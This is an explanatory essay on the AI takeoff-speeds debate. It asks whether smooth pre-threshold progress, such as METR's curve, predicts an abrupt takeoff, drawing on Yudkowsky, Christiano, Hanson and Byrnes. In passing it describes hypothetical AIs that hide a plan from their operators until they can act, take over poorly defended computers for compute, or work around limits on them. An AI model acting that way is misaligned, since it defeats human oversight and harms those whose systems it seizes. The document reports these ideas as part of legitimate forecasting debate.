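# The argument that AI progress before a criticality threshold says little about takeoff after it

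## The argument and the ideas it rests on

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers and writers disagree about how long it would last and how much warning people would get. Some expect a continuous change, in which slightly weaker systems with nearly the same effects come first, so that anyone paying attention can see it coming. Others expect an abrupt change, lasting days to months. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a gradual takeoff leaves time to test systems just short of human level and to bring governments on board, while an abrupt one would require researchers to finish the safety work in advance, without any trial and error.

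On its face, the recent record favours a gradual takeoff. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have improved along fairly smooth curves for years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks these models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. If a sudden break were coming, one might expect some sign of it by now.

Some of those who expected an abrupt takeoff reply that they expected the break later, at the point where AI can substantially improve AI, and they regard steady gains before that point as weak evidence about what follows. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, responds to the METR curve with a comparison from nuclear physics. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads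 to slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if each leads to slightly more than one, and a little extra uranium is enough to make the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that AI progress looks jumpier when viewed in other ways. For example, the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol came as a shock, even though researchers could afterwards draw a graph of the underlying methods improving.

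### The threshold argument in four steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the threshold argument runs as follows.

1. Progress in AI now depends mainly on human effort.
2. At some point AI's own contribution to AI research becomes large enough to sustain further progress.
3. Different mechanisms govern progress before and after that point.
4. Therefore the curve of progress before the point does not predict the curve after it.

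In premise 3, "different mechanisms" must mean that different things set the pace, not that different laws apply. As Yudkowsky and Soares stress, the physics of a uranium pile is the same just above the threshold as just below it. Below the threshold, the pile's activity depends on how many neutrons arrive from outside, while above it the pile's own neutrons keep the number growing. For AI, the outside input would be human work and funding.

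This leaves a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. If the same quantity governs both regimes and somebody can measure it early, then the early regime does hold information about the later one. To close the gap, a proponent has to add that nobody can yet make that early measurement for AI, and that nobody can tell from curves like METR's how strongly AI improvement drives further improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares claim something close to this. They write that nobody understands what carried human ancestors across the threshold to general intelligence, so nobody can look at a present-day AI and judge how near it is to a similar point. Better measurement could weaken this claim, because it rests on current ignorance.

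The conclusion itself comes in two strengths. On the strong version, the record before the threshold is no evidence at all about the speed of progress after it. On the weak version it is evidence, only poor evidence. Probability theory makes the difference exact. Call the smooth record S, and compare two hypotheses, that takeoff will be abrupt and that it will be continuous. The strong version requires that

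P(S | abrupt) = P(S | continuous),

which means that a smooth record was exactly as likely on either hypothesis, so that seeing it should move nobody's opinion. The weak version requires only that the two probabilities lie close together. To take invented numbers, suppose that a smooth record had a 90% chance under continuity and a 60% chance under abruptness. Somebody who began at even odds should then move to 60–40 in favour of continuity, which is a real shift but not a large one.

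Yudkowsky's statements fit the weak version better. In the 2021 debate that Astral Codex Ten recounts, he said that the smooth trends "don't tell us much we want to know", not that they tell us nothing. Stronger evidence comes from Yudkowsky (2008), *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, which lists the paths that his theory allowed. On one of them, programmers build a mind that performs many tasks well but cannot handle AI theory, and it improves with "something like smoothness", driven by its researchers, perhaps all the way to average human capability. He called this path less likely than a runaway that starts at a lower level, and he conceded that it would count against him "to some degree". An outcome that counts against a theory is evidence, so the concession is hard to reconcile with the strong version. The 2008 text also qualifies the reply that proponents never expected the break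 so early, since Yudkowsky allowed for a long smooth climb but did not predict one.

A defender can still save part of the strong version. A long stretch of smooth, researcher-driven progress may show that the feedback starts at a higher level of ability than Yudkowsky guessed, while leaving open how fast AI would improve once it started. This narrower claim about speed after the threshold is the one at issue here. Even so, the two camps' expectations about the years before takeoff differ somewhat. Astral Codex Ten first describes the two views as predicting the same world right up to the end, but then reports that Yudkowsky and his opponent, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, found a way to bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely than Christiano did.

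### Feedback loops, criticality and the multiplication factor

A feedback loop is a process that uses its own output as an input. AI research would become one if AI systems did the research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes how Tom Davidson, who studies this scenario at the research organisation Forethought, pictures it. Perhaps a few dozen top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of AI could design the next. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that every improvement increases the ability to make further ones.

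Feedback alone does not produce a runaway. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team did use its tools this way, and they were years ahead of their time. But by Hanson's account, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

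Whether a loop grows or dies away depends on how much each round passes on to the next, as in a nuclear pile. A pile is a heap of uranium, layered with graphite in early designs. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the heap, and others split more uranium atoms, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If a heap starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.9, about 349 remain after ten rounds and about 5 after fifty. If k is 1.1, there are about 2,594 after ten rounds and more than 117,000 after fifty. Criticality is the point at which k reaches 1 and the reaction sustains itself. A pile with k below 1 is sub-critical and stays active only as long as neutrons keep coming in from outside.

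The proponents have in mind the pile at the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps on 2 December 1942. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled, until a further pull of twelve inches made it climb without levelling off, doubling every two minutes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, gave k for that reaction as 1.0006 and contrasted it with 0.9994, a tiny difference in k that greatly changes how the pile behaves.

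For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to. Astral Codex Ten illustrates what could raise or lower it with a thought experiment about a person who can edit his own brain and, after a year of study, finds a change that makes him slightly smarter. His next discovery might take longer, because he has already made the easy ones, or less time, because he is now smarter. If the difficulty grows faster than his ability, his progress slows with each round, and if his ability grows faster, it speeds up. Astral Codex Ten prefers this framing to criticality. Discoveries don't get lost the way neutrons do, so any AI that can keep improving itself is "critical" in some sense, and the open question is how quickly the rounds follow one another.

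In AI, as in a nuclear reaction, a multiplication factor k above 1 does not by itself make the process fast. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) sketches three cases. With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each extra unit of AI research yields less and less and the effort peters out. With k slightly above 1, there is "intelligence combustion". The world economy already behaves this way, growing exponentially as people reinvest what they produce, and AI would speed it up gradually, leaving humans some chance to react. An "intelligence explosion" requires both k well above 1 and short rounds of improvement, as with an AI that can rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Only this third case is an abrupt takeoff, so a proponent has to show that progress would be fast past the threshold, as well as that the threshold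 exists.

Yudkowsky has acknowledged limits to the comparison between AI and a nuclear pile. In the 2013 paper he noted that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intended the pile only as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he called the comparison inexact, since a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, and each gain has to be a new invention. An AI's k would then be an average that shows up only across many improvements, whereas a pile's k is a physical property that Fermi could calculate.

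Proponents also compare humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, has much the same parts, and evolved in small steps, yet only humans have been to the moon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky as writing that this gap "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence itself, one that would exist even if no mind ever improved its own design. This is a different kind of threshold from the feedback loop in premise 2, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

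### How the debate developed

The idea that machine intelligence could drive its own growth goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". More than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used the phrase in the title of a 2026 paper on automating AI research, according to *Millions of Digital Researchers*, a report on the Israeli news site Srugim.

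Yudkowsky was using the nuclear comparison by 2006, when he warned in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that an AI's ability could leap upward once it passed a "threshold of criticality". He told the story of Fermi's pile at length in November 2008, during a blog debate with Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, much as farming and industry had, through many inventors and firms building on each other's work, whereas Yudkowsky thought the decisive stretch could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using that ability to improve itself, and called for formal models in place of rival historical analogies.

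Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. As a test, it predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. When he debated Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano held that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly equal but behave very differently. Someone who expects continuous progress can still expect takeoff to be soon and fast. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has since come to expect very rapid progress very soon.

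The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers, although the book's main thesis, that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, does not depend on it. In the supplement they say that thresholds matter "not all that much" to that thesis, because AI that overtook humans slowly would be just as dangerous in the end. They raise thresholds because, if one lies ahead, waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything may leave very little time to act.

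## The case that progress before the threshold tells us little

Extrapolating from past progress can mislead when the conditions behind that progress change. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining that Fermi had not understood uranium. Fermi could calculate when the neutron level would stop leveling off after each adjustment, because he knew what each neutron would do. Someone who had only the graph of neutron levels would have seen the line rise and flatten several times, expected it to flatten again, and kept making adjustments. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are closer to that person than to Fermi. They can measure how fast AI improves, but they have no theory of thinking that would let them calculate how much further improvement each gain will bring.

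The story shows that a graph can mislead in this way, but not that graphs of AI progress do. Since Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy, he needs separate reasons to think that AI would behave like a pile whose k has passed 1. He also mentions that an AI with goals of its own might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, which helps his case because uranium does not resist when somebody pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into the pile.

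### What each value of k would mean for AI

Yudkowsky argues separately for each of his three cases and describes the future that would follow from each. His argument for the "fizzle", where k is below 1, starts from the observation that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that put w units of work into improving itself would then gain only about log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is about 6.908 units, using the natural logarithm. If the AI adds that gain to its work and tries again, the gain rises only to about 6.915, and a third attempt adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In this future, engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would get little more done than one, and people would remain cheaper than AI for most skilled work.

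The argument for "combustion", with k slightly above 1, is modeled on the steady growth of the world economy. On this view, a single AI, even one at human level, would add only a tiny fraction to all the progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributes this position roughly to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Combustion could still be fast by ordinary standards, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

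The "explosion" requires what Yudkowsky calls a "prompt" k far above 1. Most neutrons in a pile come out the moment an atom splits, and prompt k counts only these. A few arrive later, from the decay of the fragments. The reaction grows slowly if it needs the late neutrons to sustain itself, and extremely fast if it doesn't. For AI, the late neutrons correspond to gains that have to wait for something like a new chip factory, and the prompt ones to gains from better software or from renting existing computers.

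Yudkowsky gives two reasons to think AI could reach this state. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors, which suggests that intelligence does not become drastically harder to improve as it rises. And people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, so the record of human progress does not include the kind of reinvestment that matters most. He adds that the three cases are points on a spectrum that combines several separate variables into one.

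### Why a trend may stop holding

Yudkowsky explains his distrust of extrapolation with an example from economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, during years when the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank let inflation rise to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists need a model of the underlying causes to predict the effect of a new policy, because the observed pattern may depend on the old policy.

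Yudkowsky applies the Lucas critique to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Human engineers with unchanging brains produced this regularity, so the law describes the engineers as well as the chips. If the engineers themselves ran on chips, each faster generation of chips would also make the engineers faster. In a naive calculation, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that takes 4.5, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky rejects that result and concludes only that progress should outrun the old trend, unless chips happened to become much harder to design just as AI began designing them. As an extreme case, he imagines minds that think a million times faster than people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds, and argues that it would be strange if they still took 18 months to develop the next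 generation of chips.

Hanson defended extrapolation with what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting a project from how similar projects went. People who forecast from a project's inner details tend to do worse. Hanson counted perhaps four earlier jumps to a faster kind of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and used them as a guide to the next. He also warned against new abstractions, such as the "difficulty" of designing a chip, that nobody has tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of precedents. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and another participant in these debates chose failed prophecies of a new world.

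Yudkowsky concedes that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. This limits how much he can conclude from the Lucas critique, which gives a reason to distrust the old curve after conditions change but not a way to predict the new one. For example, knowing that the Phillips curve had broken down was not enough to predict how high inflation would go.

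### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky's argument about the new curve is called "folding in". It starts with a difficulty curve, which relates the total work put into improving a mind to the ability the mind has reached. During human evolution, natural selection supplied this work from outside at a roughly steady rate, and Yudkowsky thinks ability rose in proportion to the accumulated work, or somewhat faster. He then keeps the same difficulty curve but has the mind do the work of improving itself, so its current ability determines how fast it climbs the curve.

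Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* compares this change with the difference between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. Interest adds the same amount every year if the owner spends it, but compounds if the owner reinvests it. A single round of self-improvement is not enough to start compounding. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky gives the example of programmers who run a compiler, a program that turns code into a faster form, on itself. The compiler speeds itself up once and then stops improving, like an investor who buys a single bond.

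A simple formula shows how much the source of the work can matter. Let W be the accumulated work and let ability be W raised to some power a. If a is below 1, each further unit of work yields less than the last, and if a is above 1, it yields more. Start with W = 1. In the unfolded case, W grows by one unit per unit of time. In the folded case, W grows at a rate equal to the current ability, so that

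dW/dt = W^a.

| Value of a | Ability at time 10, steady outside work | Ability at time 10, work set by own ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 36 | no finite value (runs to infinity at time 2) |

Under steady outside work, the three curves differ by a factor of about eleven. After folding, one is still rising slowly while another has risen beyond the scale.

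This kind of reasoning leads Yudkowsky to predict "bottleneck or breakthrough". A self-improving mind without outside help should either get stuck at a low level, because it is not clever enough to find improvements that matter, or break through into a fast explosion. Minds that improve themselves slowly and steadily would lie on the border between these outcomes. He thinks the border may be narrow, and that a mind on it would not stay there long, because each improvement moves it closer to the breakthrough. In *Hard Takeoff* he called the border the "soft takeoff keyhole" and argued that an AI could pass through it only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law.

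If he is right, nobody should expect years of slow self-improvement by AI. Until the breakthrough, an AI could not keep improving without its human researchers, and the visible progress would mostly reflect their work.

The mathematics alone does not show that the border is narrow. When a is 0.5 in the folded case, ability grows by the same amount in every unit of time, forever, which is the steady self-improvement that is supposed to be rare. Any value of a below 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's compound-interest equation can take any value and that no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how someone who considers exact predictions impossible could rule out a gentle takeoff.

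Yudkowsky answered that the keyhole concerns human timescales. Most possible speeds are far too slow for people to care about or far too fast for them to follow, much as most of the universe is too hot or too cold to live in. But an AI's speed is not a random draw from all possible speeds. As the second reader pointed out, its growth starts out on a human timescale, because people will do the work of improving AI for years before it can take over that work, and it will depend on the human economy for some time afterwards.

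Yudkowsky's preference for the lower rows of the table therefore depends on his interpretation of evolution, and he accepts that the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineering and AI engineering almost certainly differ.

He also expected sudden jumps that no smooth formula would capture. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI whose planned changes to itself would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many. If 10,000 times the computing power made it work only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the added machines. A plot of the AI's earlier progress would have shown no sign of this.

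The table assumes steady outside work, but the work that people put into AI has been growing. Suppose it grows exponentially, so that W = e^(gt) for some growth rate g. Ability is then e^(agt), a smooth exponential whatever the value of a. Rapidly growing effort with poor returns could produce the same curve as slowly growing effort with excellent returns, but the two cases would turn out very differently after folding. A curve of ability over time, such as METR's, is therefore not enough to determine which case we are in. Someone who also measured the growth of effort could estimate a, at least roughly. This is good support for the weak version of the threshold argument, that the record is poor evidence, but it doesn't support the strong version, that the record is no evidence at all.

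Yudkowsky himself treats the absence of an intelligence explosion so far as evidence in one respect. He notes that new AI designs keep passing earlier ones in some combination of intelligence and amount of search, and that none has set off an explosion. He reasons that the next such design therefore has much less than a 50% chance of doing so, while the chance that some design will do so over the coming decades is much higher. He mentions Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened so far. If 60 such designs had appeared without an explosion, the rule would give about a 1.6% chance for the next one and about 50% for at least one of the next 60. The count of 60 is invented and these are not estimates for AI, but the example illustrates how a long record without an explosion can be reassuring about next year and much less so about the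 next few decades.

### Precursors with most of the technology and little of the impact

In his 2021 response to Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky extended the argument from AI that improves itself to AI's effects on the world. Christiano had reasoned that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a precursor but denied that one with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact.

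He gave examples from several fields. An hour before it went critical, the Chicago pile was nearly critical but produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes. He knew of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had used almost all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have got nowhere near a tenth of the way to the moon.

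Yudkowsky argued that a small difference can become a large one in the step from technology to ability, and again in the step from ability to effect. In the first step, AlphaGo added only a modest amount to earlier AI methods, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. In the second, an AI that could hide 95% of a plan from its operators would have reason to wait, because they would catch it, but one that could hide the whole plan would have reason to act. Regulation can also keep greater ability from having much effect. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and approval takes up the rest of the time, an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay on trend until an AI could get around such obstacles altogether, and he rejected Christiano's test based on the growth of output.

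These cases show that similar technologies can have different impacts. They do not show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose examples in which it did and did not count the technologies whose impact grew gradually as they improved. He said that he was describing possibilities that Christiano's premise left open, and that no single one was essential to his view. Christiano discounts the chimpanzee case because evolution, unlike AI companies, was not selecting for usefulness.

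In the same exchange, Yudkowsky made his remark about multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 in reply to Christiano's point that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. He thought this point established the order of events but not the time between them, which could be five years or five days. In his view, people went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by the standards of evolution. He thought the equivalent gap for AI might be a month, or even an hour.

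The arithmetic supports his argument less than the remark suggests. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and has no outside source, after 1,000 rounds it has about 368 at k = 0.999 and about 2,717 at k = 1.001. The difference becomes overwhelming only after 10,000 rounds, with none left in one pile and almost 22 million in the other. A nuclear reaction can go through 10,000 rounds in about a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, 1,000 rounds would take more than 80 years. So barely crossing k = 1 would not produce an abrupt takeoff, and the comparison between 0.999 and 1.001 is no evidence that the rounds would be short or that k would keep rising quickly.

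### What proponents make of language models

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called them some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, which he considered close to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But they did not persuade him that enlarging the same design to the scale of a human brain would produce human-level ability.

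Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3's ability as broad but shallow. He thought that training on enormous amounts of text had taught the model to recombine what people had written, but had not given it the depth to invent anything. Ngo asked what he would say if a later model could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said a model could do this without any ability to do science if its points came from text it was trained on.

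That answer makes the threshold argument hard to test, because much progress could happen without counting as progress towards the threshold. Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky could not recall any particular predictions, and said that his model of the future did not usually produce them. Smooth progress is only weak evidence against a theory that made few predictions about the period, but it still makes a rival theory that predicted it more likely by comparison.

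Yudkowsky did make one guess that evidence could count for or against. He suspected that training of this kind, without much general intelligence, would reach its limits somewhere below the ability of a "village idiot". Ngo called this a strong prediction. Models have since become better at mathematics, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. This progress makes the guess harder to defend unless one regards the mathematics as shallow too.

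The supplement gives the 2025 form of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve is smooth and give two reasons not to be reassured by it. The first does not depend on a threshold. If bacteria in a dish double every hour, a day or two passes before anyone can see the colony, and a few hours later it covers the dish. An observer who extended the curve would predict this correctly but might still have too little time to act. Someone who holds the continuity view can accept this argument.

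The second reason is that a smooth increase in one quantity can take AI past a point where its practical abilities jump. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that today's models may lack some piece, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and that general ability may "click" into place when developers supply it. They also write that a model three or four times larger might be enough (roughly the size difference between chimpanzee and human brains), or that AI might need an entirely new design and a decade of research. In a note, they add that models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is about five fourfold increases, and none of them opened a gap like the one between apes and humans. Size alone therefore looks unlikely to be the missing piece,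 although this growth is weaker evidence about memory or a new design.

One reviewer disputed their claim that the book's thesis would hold even if takeoff were slow. The reviewer argued that the book's story makes sense only if the first human-level AI differs radically from earlier systems, since otherwise people could learn from those systems. A defender replied that an AI's aims can shift whenever it learns to think better, as people routinely do, and that this problem would arise in a slow takeoff too.

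Steven Byrnes gives past progress even less weight than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never grow into superintelligence, and that a quite different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain eventually will. If so, the smooth progress of language models is weak evidence about how the new kind will develop. Byrnes guesses that once the new kind does anything impressive, between 0 and 30 person-years of research will get it to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same gap takes millions of person-years. He also thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. On these assumptions, takeoff would be abrupt even if AI never improved itself.

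Byrnes admits that technologies with great profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier, though he lists exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. His best evidence is the human brain, which shows that a more capable way of learning exists but not that the first working version would need little compute. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that developers would probably get the new method working on a huge cluster first. The commenter expected somebody to have a more compute-intensive system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes's case also depends on his forecast that language models will fall short, and he expected that people would learn "quite soon" whether he was right.

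## Which threshold proponents have in mind

Proponents use "threshold" to mean different things. Byrnes expects the break to come with a new way of learning, while in the comparison with Fermi's pile it comes when AI starts to improve itself. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff, Yudkowsky gave three descriptions of the AI that ends the world. It would be the first that "scaled with compute", meaning that it kept improving as developers added computing power, the first to acquire "the real core of generality", or the first whose multiplication factor passed 1. The core of generality is a supposed set of abilities that lets a mind handle subjects far outside what it has learned or evolved to do.

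He joined these with "and/or", so it is unclear whether he meant one event described in three ways or three separate events, any of which would be enough. Two more candidates come up elsewhere: the point at which AI takes over AI research, and the arrival of some missing ability such as long-term memory. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider several possibilities and conclude that people have "no idea where the thresholds are or how close we are to them". How much this ignorance supports the threshold argument depends on the candidate, because some would be much easier to see coming than others.

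### Self-improvement and the automation of research

Self-improvement sustains itself when k passes 1. The clearest sign would be progress that continued after people stopped contributing, like the neutron count that kept climbing in the Chicago reactor. No company is likely to halt its researchers' work to test for this. But k also has a value below the threshold, so researchers can try to estimate it early by working out how much of each improvement came from AI's own work and how much further improvement followed.

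The automation of research is a different threshold, though people often treat the two as the same. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) places the critical point where AI systems become better than top human engineers at improving AI. She warns that developers could pass it without realising, because new models often have abilities that surprise the people who trained them. She also describes a way to watch for it using METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared models with more than 50 human experts. In results from November 2024, the models beat the experts when both had two hours and lost when both had eight. Models have improved a great deal since, but scores rising towards the human level would be a visible sign that the threshold was approaching. A test lasting a few hours may still leave out something that real research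 needs.

Yudkowsky puts his threshold before AI research is fully automated. In the 2021 debate, Christiano said he expected AI to automate AI research gradually. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and therefore doesn't happen, though he did not want to be definite before he understood what the phrase meant.

Either threshold could come first. AI could do all the research while k stayed below 1 if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than AI's ability to make them. k could also pass 1 while people were still better researchers than any AI, which is the case Yudkowsky argued for in 2013.

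### How capable the first self-improving AI would have to be

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky accepted that such a machine would be enough to start an explosion but thought the requirement much too strong, since an AI might be excellent at computer science and still be poor at, say, charming people.

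Yudkowsky's main evidence is that natural selection produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. It has no foresight or model of the world, and works only by mutation, recombination and the survival of whatever does well. So a very crude process can, in principle, produce a human-level mind, though evolution needed an enormous amount of search. He cites an estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 organisms, and notes that the real figure could be far higher, because observers exist only on planets where the search succeeded. Programs that imitate evolution have designed radio antennas, but even with hundredfold speedups they come nowhere near designing a spider's brain.

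Human engineers are at the other extreme from evolution, with much more insight and much less search. They built wheeled vehicles that outrun cheetahs and rockets that outfly falcons in a tiny fraction of the time evolution has had. But by 2013, neither some sixty years of human work on AI nor the AI programs of the day had set off an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI might manage what neither computer scientists nor natural selection had. It could try far more changes than a more intelligent computer scientist, and it could choose designs better than natural selection while trying far fewer. In an invented example, a researcher tries 100 changes a year and one in ten works, while an AI tries a million and one in 10,000 works. The researcher finds 10 improvements and the AI finds 100. The AI can also use each improvement in its next search, which natural selection could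 not do.

His upper bound was a hypothetical AI as able as von Neumann, running fast and in many copies, that explored computer science more deeply and broadly than human researchers ever had. He reasoned that if that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. He guessed that the true starting point lies well below that AI's level and well above an improved compiler, but said the guess rested mostly on ignorance.

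He also allowed for the opposite possibility. A mouse trying to redesign mice would probably do no better than chance, and AI below a certain level might likewise be unable to build on its own small gains. Human scientists would then have to keep improving it until it could do computer science about as well as they do. In that case, self-improvement could not take off until AI had nearly reached the research-automation threshold, and people could follow AI's progress by comparing it with human researchers.

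That comparison is misleading if an AI can succeed through sheer volume, because it could do worse than people on every test of research skill and still be improving itself. Measuring the combined effect of the AI's own attempts is harder than testing its skill but still possible, because an AI that makes a million changes to its software leaves a record of them. The threshold also depends on what developers allow. Yudkowsky noted that a careful project might require its AI to prove each change safe first. This would take more skill in computer science, so the careful project's AI would start improving itself later than a careless rival's.

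### A core of generality

Another proposed threshold is a core of generality, which doesn't depend on feedback, at least at first. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution selected human ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the resulting minds could also build spaceships. On this view, one improvement can open up many fields at once. Soares expects something similar in AI, a "sharp left turn" in which a system "slides into" a well of general abilities. He worries that the methods people had used to control its aims would then stop working.

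When Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed what would count as evidence, Yudkowsky's standard was invention, such as making a handaxe when nobody had ever seen one. Well-reviewed scientific papers would not meet it, because he thinks many published papers only rearrange scientific sentences. Ngo suggested a modest experiment in which people at the 10th percentile of intelligence would study an economics textbook for a month, then answer questions about inflation and prices alongside GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, and that a fair comparison would have people read 1,000 online arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. He also saw no more scientific talent in remixing sentences than in a calculator's arithmetic. Ngo did not find this unreasonable, but he said it made it harder to find tests on which their predictions would differ.

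Growth curves might not help identify the threshold either. Christiano asked whether graphs such as a model's error against its size would look distinctive as models reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether such graphs had jumped with the arrival of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Christiano thought they had not jumped much, partly because researchers only later began to measure the tasks on which transformers help most. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive technology might also start with no big jump on existing tasks and improve much faster on tasks that few people cared about yet.

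If Yudkowsky is right, the usual curves could look ordinary while AI acquired the core. A direct test of AI's ability to invent might detect the change better, but only late. He expected the end to follow soon after, though he allowed that in some scenarios people might be able to see about six months beforehand that he was right.

### A design that keeps improving with more computing power

Yudkowsky's "first thing that scaled with compute" is a working general mind that developers can simply enlarge. He sketched one possible recipe, which adds the ability to reflect to abilities chimpanzees already have: perception and imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills. People can't enlarge their brains, but developers with 100 times as many chips could make an artificial one 100 times larger, and it could run some thoughts 10,000 times faster. He supposed that this mind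 would have more brainpower than had gone into designing it and could therefore design a better successor, so scaling would lead to self-improvement.

The sign of crossing this threshold would be that ability keeps rising as developers add computing power. Taken literally, that description already fits language models, which have improved steadily with scale. Yet the thousandfold growth in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did not set off a takeoff. Yudkowsky must therefore mean a more general kind of design, but he gave no way to recognise one in advance. When Christiano asked what "AGI tech" (artificial general intelligence technology) was, Yudkowsky defined it for the purposes of their argument as technology "which, scaled far enough, ends the world".

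Ngo objected that developers in 2021 could not easily make a trained network do better by giving it more computing power while it worked on a problem. Yudkowsky answered that people were likely to improve on any design with this weakness, plausibly before general intelligence arrived. They have since done so with OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and the "reasoning" models that followed, which spend extra computing power working through a problem before they answer. This has made models much better at mathematics and programming, again without an abrupt takeoff.

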